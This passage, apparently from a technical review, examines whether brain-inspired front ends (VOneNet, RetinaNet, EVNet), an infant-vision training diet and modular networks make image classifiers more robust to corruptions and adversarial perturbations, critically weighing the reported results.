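with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an average response the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. It stays on after training, which means that the same photograph can get different answers on different runs.

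A trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to the 64 that the next part of ResNet-50 takes as input, and the rest of the network learns from ImageNet in the usual way.

The VOneBlock is close to being a module because it does one job and the later layers receive its output, not the original pixels. It turns about 150,000 pixel values into 1.6 million responses before the compression, so it restricts the kind of pattern that gets through much more than the amount of information.

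### Adding the retina

VOneNet does not model the visual processing that comes before the cortex. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds a RetinaBlock, which models the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the retina and the cortex. Three of the block's four channels imitate midget cells, which carry colour and fine detail, and the fourth imitates parasol cells, which respond to coarser patterns but not to colour. A RetinaNet is a RetinaBlock followed by an ordinary CNN, and is unrelated to the object detector of the same name. An EVNet (Early Vision Network) adds the VOneBlock between the RetinaBlock and the CNN.

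Light adaptation comes first. If x is the brightness at a pixel and m is the average brightness around it, the block computes

x_LA = (x − m) ÷ m

The block subtracts the brightness of the surroundings from that of the pixel and divides the result by the brightness of the surroundings. A pixel of brightness 120 in surroundings of 100 therefore gives 0.2. If all the light in the scene is halved, the brightnesses fall to 60 and 50, and the output is still 0.2. The block's design thus guarantees the same output under uniform dimming, which is the kind of guarantee that Salatiello argues information factorization can provide.

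Next comes a filter with a centre and a surround, a difference of two Gaussian bumps. At distance d from the middle of the filter its weight is

w(d) = exp( −d² / r_c² ) − k × exp( −d² / r_s² )

with a small centre radius r_c, a larger surround radius r_s, and k for the relative strength of the surround. This is the comparison that a ganglion cell makes. In the midget channels the filter also compares colours, for example red against green.

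The parasol channel has one more step, contrast normalisation, which divides the filter's response y by 0.3 + c, where c measures the strength of nearby responses. When y and c are both 0.1, the result is 0.25. If the contrast triples, both become 0.3 and the result is 0.5. A threefold change in contrast therefore changes the output only twofold, so a faint outline in fog loses less of its signal.

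In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2025), Piper, Oliveira and Marques rebuilt the block for full-size ImageNet photographs. They added noise to both stages and contrast normalisation to both cell types. To set the parameters, they showed moving stripes to the model cells, as physiologists do with monkeys, and searched for values that reproduced six published averages. The fit was uneven. The centre radius of the midget-type cells was 0.041 degrees, against a measured 0.042, but their excitation radius, another measure of the area that drives the cell, was 0.094 against 0.236. The search also kept widening the area for averaging brightness until it covered nearly the whole image, so the researchers replaced the local average with a global one.

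### How much accuracy the front ends add

In their 2024 abstract, Piper and colleagues report a relative improvement in robustness of 12.3% for RetinaNet and 18.5% for EVNet. Relative gains look large when the starting point is low. The test was a small version of ImageNet-C made from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes. Averaging the published accuracies over the 15 corruptions gives the following, for two different networks behind the front ends and with no added noise in any of them:

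| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.0% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-18 with VOneBlock | 57.4% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-18 with RetinaBlock | 57.6% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-18 with both (EVNet) | 55.7% | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| VGG16 with VOneBlock | 43.1% | 17.3% |
| VGG16 with RetinaBlock | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| VGG16 with both (EVNet) | 43.6% | 20.4% |

For ResNet-18, the 12.3% relative gain is therefore just under 3 percentage points, and the 18.5% gain is about 4. In snow, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 30.1% with both blocks. These are real gains by the standard of Taori and colleagues, because accuracy under the shift rose while accuracy on clean images fell. They are still small compared with the accuracy lost to corruption, as the EVNet classifies fewer than half as many corrupted images correctly as clean ones.

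Results are more mixed on full-size ImageNet photographs. Piper and colleagues measured an average accuracy on corrupted images of 38.8% for ResNet-50, 40.4% with the VOneBlock and 41.9% for the 2025 EVNet, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.4% for ResNet-50 to 72.9% with the VOneBlock and 70.4% for the EVNet. Most of the benefit came from the noise corruptions, where the EVNet gained about 10 points. On the weather corruptions, which include snow, its accuracy was 30.6%, against 36.1% for plain ResNet-50, a loss about as large as the one on clean images. The 2024 and 2025 experiments differ in image size, in the network behind the front end and in whether the front end adds noise, so it is hard to say why accuracy on weather corruptions rose in one and fell in the other.

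The loss of accuracy on clean images also depends on the rest of the network. With EfficientNet-B0, a compact CNN tuned closely to ImageNet, the front end raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.8 points and lowered it on clean images by 6.7. With CORnet-Z, a small brain-inspired network, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.3 points and lowered it on clean images by 8.5.

For changes of style, the gains depended heavily on the test. On ImageNet-Drawing, a set of ImageNet photographs that a program turned into coloured-pencil drawings, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 33.9%. On ImageNet-R, which contains real paintings, toys and cartoons, it rose by less than 3 points, and on ImageNet-Sketch it fell slightly. Taori and colleagues, who tested quite different techniques, also found larger gains on synthetic shifts than on natural ones.

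### Filters, noise or lost detail

The VOneBlock changes several things at once, and its noise and filters seem to have different effects. Dapello and colleagues reported an 18-point advantage over ResNet-50 on a benchmark that averages accuracy under adversarial attacks and on corrupted images. When Piper and colleagues repeated the comparison with a slightly modified VOneNet, accuracy under the same kinds of weak attack rose from 16.4% to 50.5%, but accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.6 points, so nearly all of the original advantage concerns attacks.

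Noise accounts for a good part of the gain in robustness. When Piper and colleagues removed the noise from the retinal stage of the EVNet, and raised it in the V1 stage to keep the total variability realistic, accuracy under attack fell from 53.8% to 48.5%, while accuracy on corrupted images stayed at 41.9%. The 2024 networks had no noise and still gained on corruptions, so that smaller benefit must come from the filters and the normalisation steps. An anonymous reviewer of the VOneNet paper had suspected that noise protects against attacks and the filters against corruptions.

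Dapello and colleagues argue that noise alone is not enough, because noise and Gabor filters together gave more protection than the sum of their separate effects. Another reviewer pointed out that the control would be unfair if the plain network's signals were larger than the VOneBlock's, because the same noise would then disturb them less.

The benefit of Gabor filters also depends on how their properties are distributed. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (by Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira) compares two VOneNets without noise, one with filter properties drawn from the measured distributions and the other with properties drawn uniformly from the same range. Barbulescu and colleagues report a relative difference in robustness of 8.72%. Averaging the published accuracies over the 15 corruptions of Tiny ImageNet gives 23.9% for the biological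 distributions, 21.8% for the uniform ones and 22.1% for plain ResNet-18. The uniform version was therefore no better than plain ResNet-18. The biological version beat the uniform one by about 2 points on average and was ahead on every corruption.

To find the reason, Barbulescu and colleagues grouped the filters by type, size and stripe frequency. For the groups that both networks contained, the next layer had learned similar weights (a correlation of 0.75). The networks differed more in how much influence each group had (a correlation of only 0.18), which the researchers calculated by multiplying the number of filters in a group by their average response and by the weights on them. In the uniform network, very small filters tuned to very fine stripes had the most influence. Those filters give the strongest responses, and monkeys have few of them.

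This might simply be because the biological front end discards fine detail, where noise does much of its damage. The researchers reject this explanation because both networks have similar numbers of filters for fine stripes, and the biological one is slightly better on clean images. Their argument is only partly convincing, since by their own measure of influence the biological mixture shifts weight from the finest detail to somewhat coarser patterns, which is a mild form of discarding detail. But blurring doesn't explain everything, because the biological mixture also helped in fog and under changed brightness. A plain ResNet-18 trained and tested on slightly blurred images would have been a useful extra control.

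Piper and colleagues removed the parts of the 2025 EVNet one at a time, retraining the network each time, and found that the parts contributed very unequally to accuracy. Without the midget-type channels, accuracy fell by almost 10 points on clean images and by 7 on corrupted ones, which is unsurprising because these channels carry all the colour. Removing the parasol-type channel or the contrast normalisation made no real difference. Removing the VOneBlock lowered accuracy under attack by 2 points but raised it from 41.9% to 42.7% on corrupted images and by about a point on clean ones. In the 2024 experiment, the gains from the retinal and V1 stages had seemed additive. On larger photographs, most of the benefit comes from a noisy centre-surround filter with light adaptation, which is much simpler than a model of V1.

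### Does the defence only hide the gradients?

White-box attackers calculate a gradient, which gives for every pixel how much a small change would raise the network's error. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in that direction:

x_next = Π[ x + α × sign(gradient) ]

where α is the step size and Π brings the image back within the permitted budget. A defence can make this attack fail without making the network more robust, by producing gradients that are zero, random or misleading. This is gradient masking. The images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker with another way of searching will find them.

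Noise can mask gradients by accident, because each calculation gives a different answer. Dapello and colleagues therefore wrote the noisy response as r + √r × ε and held ε fixed during each calculation, so that the gradient could pass through the noise back to the pixels. At every step, they averaged the gradient over 10 random draws. They also ran two standard checks and found that, as expected, accuracy fell to zero as the attack budget grew and attacks with more steps did more damage.

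In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer pointed out that dozens of earlier defences had later failed. The reviewer objected that the paper used only PGD, that its steps were so small that the attack could get stuck, and that 10 draws might be too few for such a weak signal. After Dapello and colleagues replied, the reviewer supported acceptance but was "still somewhat skeptical". They added a section of further controls to the version they posted that October.

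The 2025 experiments partly address this. When Piper and colleagues raised the number of draws from 10 to 64 on 500 test images, accuracy fell only marginally. Attacks stopped getting stronger after about 32 steps, and the main tests used 64 steps. But all their attacks were again forms of PGD, so a method that doesn't follow gradients could still find weaknesses.

The best evidence that the noise does more than mask the gradient comes from the original paper. Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off while computing the attack, which gave the attacker an exact gradient, and a large part of the robustness remained. They concluded that training with noise had made the later layers rely on more robust features. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it would take a wider range of attacks to rule it out.

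Even at face value, the protection covers only very small changes. When each colour value may change by up to 1 step out of 255, the EVNet's accuracy is 38.8% and plain ResNet-50's is 0.4%. The EVNet's accuracy falls to 3% at 4 steps and to zero at 16.

### Front ends against data augmentation

An obvious rival to a front end is to leave the network alone and distort its training photographs, a method known as data augmentation. PRIME, a method from 2022, applies random combinations of warps, filters and colour changes. Piper and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without it, and with and without their front end:

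| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Changed style | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 76.0% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 14.3% |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.5% | 39.5% | 31.3% |

PRIME raised accuracy on corrupted images by more than 13 points and slightly improved it on clean photographs, whereas the front end raised accuracy by about 3 points on corrupted images and lowered it by 5 on clean ones. PRIME's random distortions may resemble some of the test's corruptions, but PRIME also did better than the front end on changes of style, which look less like its distortions.

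Piper and colleagues emphasise that the two methods complement each other, because the EVNet with PRIME beat ResNet-50 with PRIME by 6.2 points on their combined score. That score is the average of the last three columns, and almost nine-tenths of the difference comes from the column for attacks. Somebody who cares about snow and camera noise would get nearly everything from the augmentation. The front end is more attractive to somebody who fears small adversarial changes but can't accept adversarial training, which cost 13 points on clean images. (Researchers can also change the training images in a brain-inspired way, by imitating the course of infant sight.)

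The more important alternative to a biologically inspired front end is more training data. Tiago Marques, one of the researchers behind both VOneNet and EVNet, told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that the choice is between building ever larger models, with the data and energy they need, and borrowing mechanisms from animals and people, as his team did. The EVNet paper (NeurIPS 2025) also responds to Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" by citing evidence that larger networks stop becoming more similar to the visual cortex beyond a certain size. However, a model trained on web-scale data can become more robust without resembling a brain. Piper and colleagues tested their front end with three CNNs trained on ImageNet alone, so their results don't show how much a fixed retinal front end would add to a model that has already learned from hundreds of millions of varied photographs.

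### Training a network to match recordings

Instead of building a model of V1 by hand, researchers can use recordings from a brain to guide training. Zhe Li and colleagues did this in 2019, in *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines*. They showed natural images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in visual cortex. Because single responses are so variable, they first fitted a model that predicted each neuron's typical response, and then used the predictions to calculate how similar the mouse brain's responses were for many pairs of images. A CNN learned to classify pictures while a second term in its training objective penalised any difference between its own similarities and the mouse's:

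total loss = classification error + α × mismatch in similarities

The number α sets the weight given to the mouse data. According to Dapello and colleagues' summary, matching networks to this data made them more robust to noise and white-box attacks.

This network is brain-inspired but not modular, because all its layers train together and none is fixed. The recordings serve only as an inductive bias, favouring some solutions over others. A VOneBlock can contain only what its designers understand about V1, whereas recordings may carry useful properties that nobody has described. However, using recordings does not guarantee robustness in the way that light adaptation guarantees it for dimming. The networks were also tested on much easier images, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes. A year later, Dapello and colleagues claimed that no biological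 constraint had yet given networks considerable robustness to both attacks and corruptions on a task as hard as ImageNet.

### Are more brain-like networks more robust?

Dapello and colleagues developed VOneNet after comparing 30 CNNs with monkey V1. They measured how well each network's internal signals predicted the responses of 102 V1 neurons to 450 images of textures and noise. Networks that predicted these responses better were also more accurate under very weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks that had received adversarial training.

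The causal direction is unclear, however. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the others, although they were not designed to be brain-like, so robustness to attacks may cause the resemblance as well as result from it. The correlation also concerns only attacks. In the 2025 comparison, adversarial training, the kind that had made networks most like V1, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 39.1% to 32.5%.

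Among the EVNets too, closer resemblance to the brain did not reliably bring greater robustness. Piper and colleagues scored each version on how closely its tuning properties matched those of real V1 cells. Removing the parasol-type channel lowered this score from 0.826 to 0.763 but had no effect on robustness. Removing the midget-type channels raised the score to 0.845 and shape bias from 48.9% to 77.8%, much closer to the human figure. This version was the most brain-like by both measures but performed worst on corrupted images.

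Two studies from 2024 examined the relation between robustness and the ability to predict neurons' responses further along the ventral stream. In *PLOS Computational Biology*, Yifei Ren and Pouya Bashivan asked which networks could still predict these responses when the images were unlike those used to fit the predictions. A network's performance on common out-of-distribution (OOD) tests of object recognition did not show whether it could. Adversarially robust networks often predicted the responses better, but their degree of robustness did not predict how much better.

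Spandan Madan and colleagues built MacaqueITBench from recordings of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream, made while seven monkeys viewed more than 8,000 natural images. They fitted network-based models to the neurons' responses to some images and tested them on others that differed in, for example, contrast or colour saturation. In the worst case, the models kept only about 20% of their usual predictive accuracy. The study did not test whether brain-like networks can recognise objects in unfamiliar settings, such as a dog in the snow. But a network's brain-likeness score is a weak basis for predicting robustness, because it can be high on familiar images and mostly disappear on unfamiliar ones.

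## Training on the course of infant sight

Geirhos and colleagues showed an ordinary ResNet-50 a picture of a cat with elephant skin. The network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and put a lemur second, with no cat among its top three answers. People nearly always identify such pictures by shape.

This difference looked like a good explanation for why snow and noise trouble networks more than people. Texture consists of fine local detail, such as the hairs in a dog's coat, and most corruptions damage fine detail long before they hide an outline. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to repaint the training photographs, which raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. Repainting leaves the outlines roughly in place but removes any clue to the class from the surface. It also made the network more robust to many distortions that were not in its training data. The paper's title draws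 the causal conclusion that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness".

Tim Kietzmann's group at the University of Osnabrück looked for a more natural way to produce the same preference. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026), Kietzmann said networks are fragile because they rely on texture, and that they rely on texture because of how people train them. Networks train on sharp, full-colour photographs from the start, whereas babies' vision is blurred, faint and nearly colourless at first and takes years to mature.

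In *Getting into Shape*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a "developmental visual diet". They collected published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to them. During training, a program uses these curves to degrade each photograph to match human vision at the network's simulated age, which advances by a fixed number of months with every epoch (one pass through the training images). The tests use ordinary photographs. The diet adds nothing to the network, unlike a fixed copy of the retina or V1, so the method is brain-inspired but not modular.

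### Three transformations

The first transformation imitates acuity, the ability to see fine detail, by blurring the image. Opticians write acuity as a fraction, so someone with 20/600 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 600. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the blur has a radius (the standard deviation of a Gaussian) of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w ÷ (100 × x)

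The constants come from earlier research, which matched 20/600 vision with a blur of 4 pixels on an image 100 pixels wide.

The second imitates contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. A Fourier transform breaks the image down into striped patterns of different widths and angles, each with a certain power. The program deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold T and rebuilds the image from the rest:

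T = P_max × β × (1 − C) ÷ max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The number β sets how strict the threshold is at birth. Once the age passes λ months, the division makes the threshold fall faster.

The third mixes the photograph with a grey copy of itself. With S for colour sensitivity, again from 0 to 1, each pixel becomes

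I = (1 − S) × I_grey + S × I_colour

Suppose a photograph is 224 pixels wide and the simulated age is 12 months. *Synthesizing evidence about developmental patterns in human visual acuity* pools published tests of young children and estimates that acuity with both eyes open improves by about 0.47 cycles per degree each month. (A cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe.) A newborn with 20/600 vision can resolve about 1 cycle per degree, so at that rate a child reaches about 6.6 by the first birthday. An adult with 20/20 vision resolves 30, so x is 6.6/30, or 0.22, and the blur has a radius of about 1.4 pixels. The radius would be 9 pixels at birth and 0.3 in adulthood, which is too small to notice.

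The other two steps can be illustrated with a contrast sensitivity of 0.3 and a colour sensitivity of 0.4, which are round numbers not read from the fitted curves. One version of the diet sets β to 0.0001 and λ to 150. The threshold is then 0.00007 times the power of the strongest pattern. Even this small threshold removes much of the dog's fur, because the strongest component of a photograph is normally its overall brightness and power falls steeply towards finer patterns. A strong outline against a bright background survives. If a pixel of the collar has red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50, its grey value is about 95 and the mixture is 137, 77 and 77, a dull reddish brown.

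The researchers made three main versions of the diet, each with 300 epochs of training. The version that favours shape advances the simulated age by one month per epoch, so it reaches 25 years at the end of training. The balanced version advances twice as fast and reaches 25 years halfway through. The version that favours accuracy advances four times as fast, which leaves three-quarters of the training for adult vision.

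### Shape bias and hidden shapes

For the main experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave it a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. The shape-favouring diet raised the shape bias to 0.90. The balanced diet raised it to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and the accuracy-favouring diet raised it to 0.70 and accuracy slightly, to 65.03%. Lu and colleagues cite shape biases of 0.96 for adults and 0.88 for four-year-olds.

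The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In their 2025 paper, Lu and colleagues reported a shape bias of 45% for the baseline and 81% for the balanced version, with the same architecture and dataset. That is a gain of 36 points, compared with 49 in the earlier figures. The 2025 figures are medians over 16 object categories, which may explain part of the difference.

With the balanced diet, the preference for shape was already strong after only ten epochs, a simulated age of 20 months, and it largely persisted through the hundreds of epochs in which the images grew sharp and colourful. The diet also raised shape bias in other CNNs, in vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels. The researchers had tuned the diet's settings on a smaller dataset and reused them without further adjustment, so tuning for each network can't explain these results.

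A harder test uses pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as the stalls of a market, together form the outline of a cat or a teapot. A diet-trained network identified the hidden shape in 36.21% of them, compared with 21.24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large commercial model from Google that handles images and text.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers told the commercial models to act as ImageNet classifiers and choose one of 1,000 labels, and did not ask for the hidden shape. A model that labels the scene has answered reasonably but scores nothing for shape, so the score depends both on whether a model can recognise the shape and on whether it treats the shape as the subject of the picture. Companies have since replaced those models with more capable ones. The diet-trained network's score is still notable for such a small system, though it missed the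 shape in nearly two-thirds of the pictures.

### Corruptions and attacks

The researchers then compared the balanced version with the ResNet-50 baseline on 16 kinds of degradation, each at five strengths. At the high strengths, the balanced version was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and difficult weather such as snow, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. ap Verlag's *Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster* mentions gains of up to fivefold in some cases. When the baseline's accuracy is very low, even a small absolute gain produces a large multiple. The results also aren't comparable with those for EVNet or PRIME, because the set of corruptions differs from ImageNet-C.

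Some of these conditions somewhat resembled the network's training. Early on, it trained on blurred images, and its training also deleted weak frequencies, which is roughly what JPEG compression does. The baseline was partly prepared too, since both networks trained with random blur, greyscale and changes of brightness. Noise and snow are better tests because the network's training included neither.

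In a separate test with steadily increasing blur, the diet-trained network's accuracy on objects and faces declined about as gradually as that of 20 human participants, while the baseline's dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the diet-trained network responds to blur more like a person does, but weaker evidence that it can handle unexpected conditions.

Under projected gradient descent, the white-box attack also used to test VOneNet, accuracy rose from 11% for the baseline to 39%. Under two simpler gradient-based attacks, it rose from 17% to 40% and from 13% to 32%. The finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no added noise, so gradient masking is less of a concern than with VOneNet. But the attacks were extremely weak. The strongest projected-gradient attack could change each colour value by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one step on the usual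 scale of 255 and too little to store in an ordinary image file.

The researchers also report better results against "black-box attacks", including about three times the baseline's accuracy under strong impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. These attacks used random noise that was not designed to make this network fail, so they should be counted as corruptions. How well the network would resist a deliberate black-box attack remains unclear.

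Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, protected networks against white-box attacks but helped less against other kinds of degradation. Under the strongest impulse noise, the diet-trained network was about twice as accurate as the adversarially trained ones. It also matched or beat them on most natural degradations, though not on JPEG compression, and adversarial training took 4.62 times as much computing time. The diet is therefore better suited to uses where the main concern is weather or poor cameras rather than deliberate attacks.

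### Contrast, blur and order

To find which part of the diet was responsible for the shape bias, the researchers trained networks with only one part at a time. The development of contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, and the development of acuity alone gave 0.41, barely more than the baseline. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is large, and it is surprising because earlier work on infant vision in networks had concentrated on blur.

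The researchers' explanation is that blur removes fine patterns, whether strong or weak, and leaves faint, coarse ones that look like smooth texture. The contrast threshold keeps strong patterns, which carry most of an object's structure, and removes weak ones at every scale. Human contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so training on this schedule excludes weak patterns for longer.

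Contrast was also the most important part of the diet for robustness. The blur and colour parts each helped with some kinds of blurred images and with JPEG compression, but did little for noise or weather. The whole diet gave the largest gains overall.

The contrast threshold only roughly matches human development. A baby's sensitivity to contrast depends on the width of the stripes as well as on age, while the main version of the diet uses one value for all widths. More faithful versions gave similar results, which supports the simplification but also suggests that the exact biology matters less than removing weak detail early in training.

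The order of the simulated ages also mattered. From about 20 months onwards, the network had a lower shape bias when the researchers shuffled the ages than when they kept them in chronological order, on average over three runs of each. Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants* describes research that also found an advantage for developmental order, in networks trained on footage from infants' head-mounted cameras.

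Lu's group concludes that the diet does more than random data augmentation. This seems right, but shuffling also changes which images come last. The chronological network finishes its training on clear photographs like those in the tests, while the shuffled one receives degraded images until the end. A fairer comparison would follow the shuffled diet with a long period of clear photographs.

### Does shape bias cause robustness?

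Across the three versions of the diet, robustness mostly rose with shape bias. The accuracy-favouring network was the least robust, and the shape-favouring one was usually the most robust. This is consistent with shape bias causing robustness, but the networks with more shape bias also spent more of their training on degraded images, which could have made them robust directly.

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021), Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and co-authors tested whether shape bias explains why networks trained on stylised images are more robust. They trained networks on various combinations of natural photographs, edge drawings and stylised images. Stylised images were essential for high robustness to corruptions, but robustness had no clear correlation with shape bias. They concluded that the variety of styles produced the robustness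 and that shape bias was a by-product.

The EVNet without midget-type channels is another counterexample, because it had a much higher shape bias than the full EVNet but did worse on corrupted images. It also lacked colour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape bias.

A network with a high shape bias need not recognise whole shapes. The Osnabrück group found that style-transferred training gave a high shape bias but poor recognition of shapes hidden in scenes. A network can identify the cat with elephant skin by picking out an ear or a paw. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested this with silhouettes of animals, which have no texture. They rearranged each silhouette to disrupt its overall configuration while preserving its local contours. This made people less accurate but hardly affected the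 networks, which suggests that the networks had been relying on parts of the shape.

The ratio can also hide poor recognition of shape, as Kim and colleagues pointed out. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports results for five top-performing networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. When the only shape cue was an object's outer contour, the networks slightly favoured shape, classifying pictures correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People told to go by shape were correct in 87% of trials. The two tests differed, but the networks got only 61% right even when either cue counted as correct. Making these networks ignore texture would not by itself teach them to recognise outlines.

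The diet's results on hidden shapes are therefore more informative than its shape bias. They suggest that the networks learned something about overall form that style-transferred networks did not. We don't yet know whether this explains why they perform better on images with snow. It is at least as plausible that learning without weak, fine detail produces both effects separately.

### From small networks to large ones

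The study of the diet has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to ap Verlag, it was the cover story, and the small models beat large current systems in several central areas of robustness. But the comparisons with large systems concerned shape bias and hidden shapes. The tests of corruptions and attacks compared diet-trained networks with ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same kind, mostly ResNet-50, so they don't show whether a small diet-trained network handles corruptions such as snow as well as a large general model does. Some large general models match people on unfamiliar distortions without any such diet.

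Only the accuracy-favouring version avoided losing accuracy on ecoset, and it was the least robust of the three, so Infobae overstates the result when it says that the method lets smaller networks train on less data without losing accuracy or robustness. Kietzmann's claims in the remarks Infobae quotes are more modest. He calls the diet a small-scale alternative to scaling up and says that it barely affects training time, since it only processes the images beforehand.

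Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, provide some independent support for a developmental diet, though they did not replicate Lu's version. They trained networks without labels on videos of objects or on recordings from cameras that infants wore. Colour and acuity develop over the course of their diet, which also exploits the continuity of video, where successive frames usually show the same thing. Networks that started with this diet and then had standard training did better than networks with standard training alone, both on familiar kinds of images and on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. In tests with corrupted images, each part of the diet helped by itself, including acuity. This makes it harder to generalise from Lu's finding that contrast accounts for most of the benefit, though the training methods and data were quite different.

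Difficulty with outlines also seems widespread among current networks. The dpa-AFX report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes how Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. When the researchers filled outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses, people still recognised the animals, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Models trained on images with text were generally more human-like, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. More varied data had therefore not been enough to solve this problem.

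Lu's group trained on at most 1.5 million images, so their results cannot show what the diet would add to a general model trained on hundreds of millions. Trying it would cost little relative to training such a model. The benefit might well be smaller, because web photographs already include many that are blurred, dim or faded. But those appear in no particular order, and order was part of what helped the small networks.

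## Separate modules for separate parts of a visual task

Some researchers divide a network into modules, so that one deals with an object's category, for instance, and another with its angle or colour. They hope this will help with new combinations of familiar factors, such as a blue mug at an angle from which the network has seen only other objects. A retina-like front end changes a network's first stage and a developmental diet changes its training images, but neither divides the rest of the network.

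Suppose a system has to name the shape and colour of objects that come in ten shapes and ten colours. That makes 100 combinations. A network that treats each combination as a class of its own needs examples of all 100, while a system with a shape module and a colour module has only 20 values to learn. In general, k factors with n values each give

combinations = n^k

values to learn = n × k

so four factors with ten values each make 10,000 combinations out of 40 values.

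Ten objects could show all ten shapes and all ten colours if each shape came in a different colour. But a shape module trained only on those objects could identify every shape from its colour, and it would then fail on new pairings. The training data therefore have to mix shapes and colours enough to make such shortcuts fail, which takes more than ten combinations but may take far fewer than 100.

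The task also has to split in the same way as the modules. A system can't judge ripeness by treating fruit and colour separately, because green is normal for a ripe lime but suggests that a tomato is unripe. It has to learn about particular combinations of fruit and colour. Similarly, a module that ignored rotation couldn't tell a handwritten 6 from a 9, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

### Learning half of a hill

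Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, include an example that is simple enough to work through by hand. A network receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and has to output the height of a round hill (a two-dimensional Gaussian) at that point:

f(x1, x2) = exp( −2 × (x1² + x2²) )

All the points lie within 1 unit of the summit. In training, x1 and x2 always have the same sign, so the points cover two opposite quadrants of the hill. The test uses the other two quadrants, where the signs differ.

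The modular network passes each number through its own block of layers, and a shared block then combines the two results. Qian and colleagues compared it with a fully connected network that had the same number of layers and units, and with a "bottleneck" network in which both inputs can affect both intermediate results. The modular network was nearly as accurate on the missing quadrants as on the training ones. The other two did much worse on the missing quadrants.

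This works because the hill splits into functions of one number each:

f(x1, x2) = χ( ψ(x1) + ψ(x2) ), with ψ(x) = x² and χ(s) = exp(−2s)

At the test point (0.5, −0.5), both modules receive inputs they were trained on, the first at points such as (0.5, 0.5) and the second at points such as (−0.5, −0.5). If both have learned to square their input, each returns 0.25. The shared block receives their sum, 0.5, which also occurred in training, and correctly outputs exp(−1), or about 0.37. When Qian and colleagues plotted what the modules had learned, the curves were squares, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. The modular network also did best when they replaced the hill with randomly chosen wave functions and trained on scattered patches.

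But the modules don't guarantee this result. In about two or three runs out of 20, the modular network found another solution that fits the training quadrants equally well. In its simplest form, each module returns x² for a positive number and −x² for a negative one, and the shared block gives the same output whether the total is positive or negative. At (0.5, −0.5), the two results cancel, so the network outputs 1, the height of the summit. Qian and colleagues dropped the five highest and five lowest errors before averaging the 20 runs, so their averages don't include these failures.

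Now suppose the two inputs interact, so that the correct output is the same hill where their signs agree and zero where they differ. The training examples don't change, so the modular network usually learns the same round hill and outputs 0.37 instead of 0 at (0.5, −0.5). The correct output now depends on whether the signs match, which neither module can determine alone. The shared block could in principle learn this, but no training example requires it to, so the inductive bias that helped with the first hill doesn't help here.

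### Shared and separate networks for category and viewpoint

In the hill task, the network receives the two factors as separate numbers. A photograph mixes them, since the same pixels carry a car's model and its angle. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, tested whether separate networks still help in that case. They trained CNNs from scratch to report both the category and the viewpoint of an object (for the digits, "viewpoint" means position or size):

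| Dataset | Content | Combinations | Held out | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab | Photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 | 70,000 |
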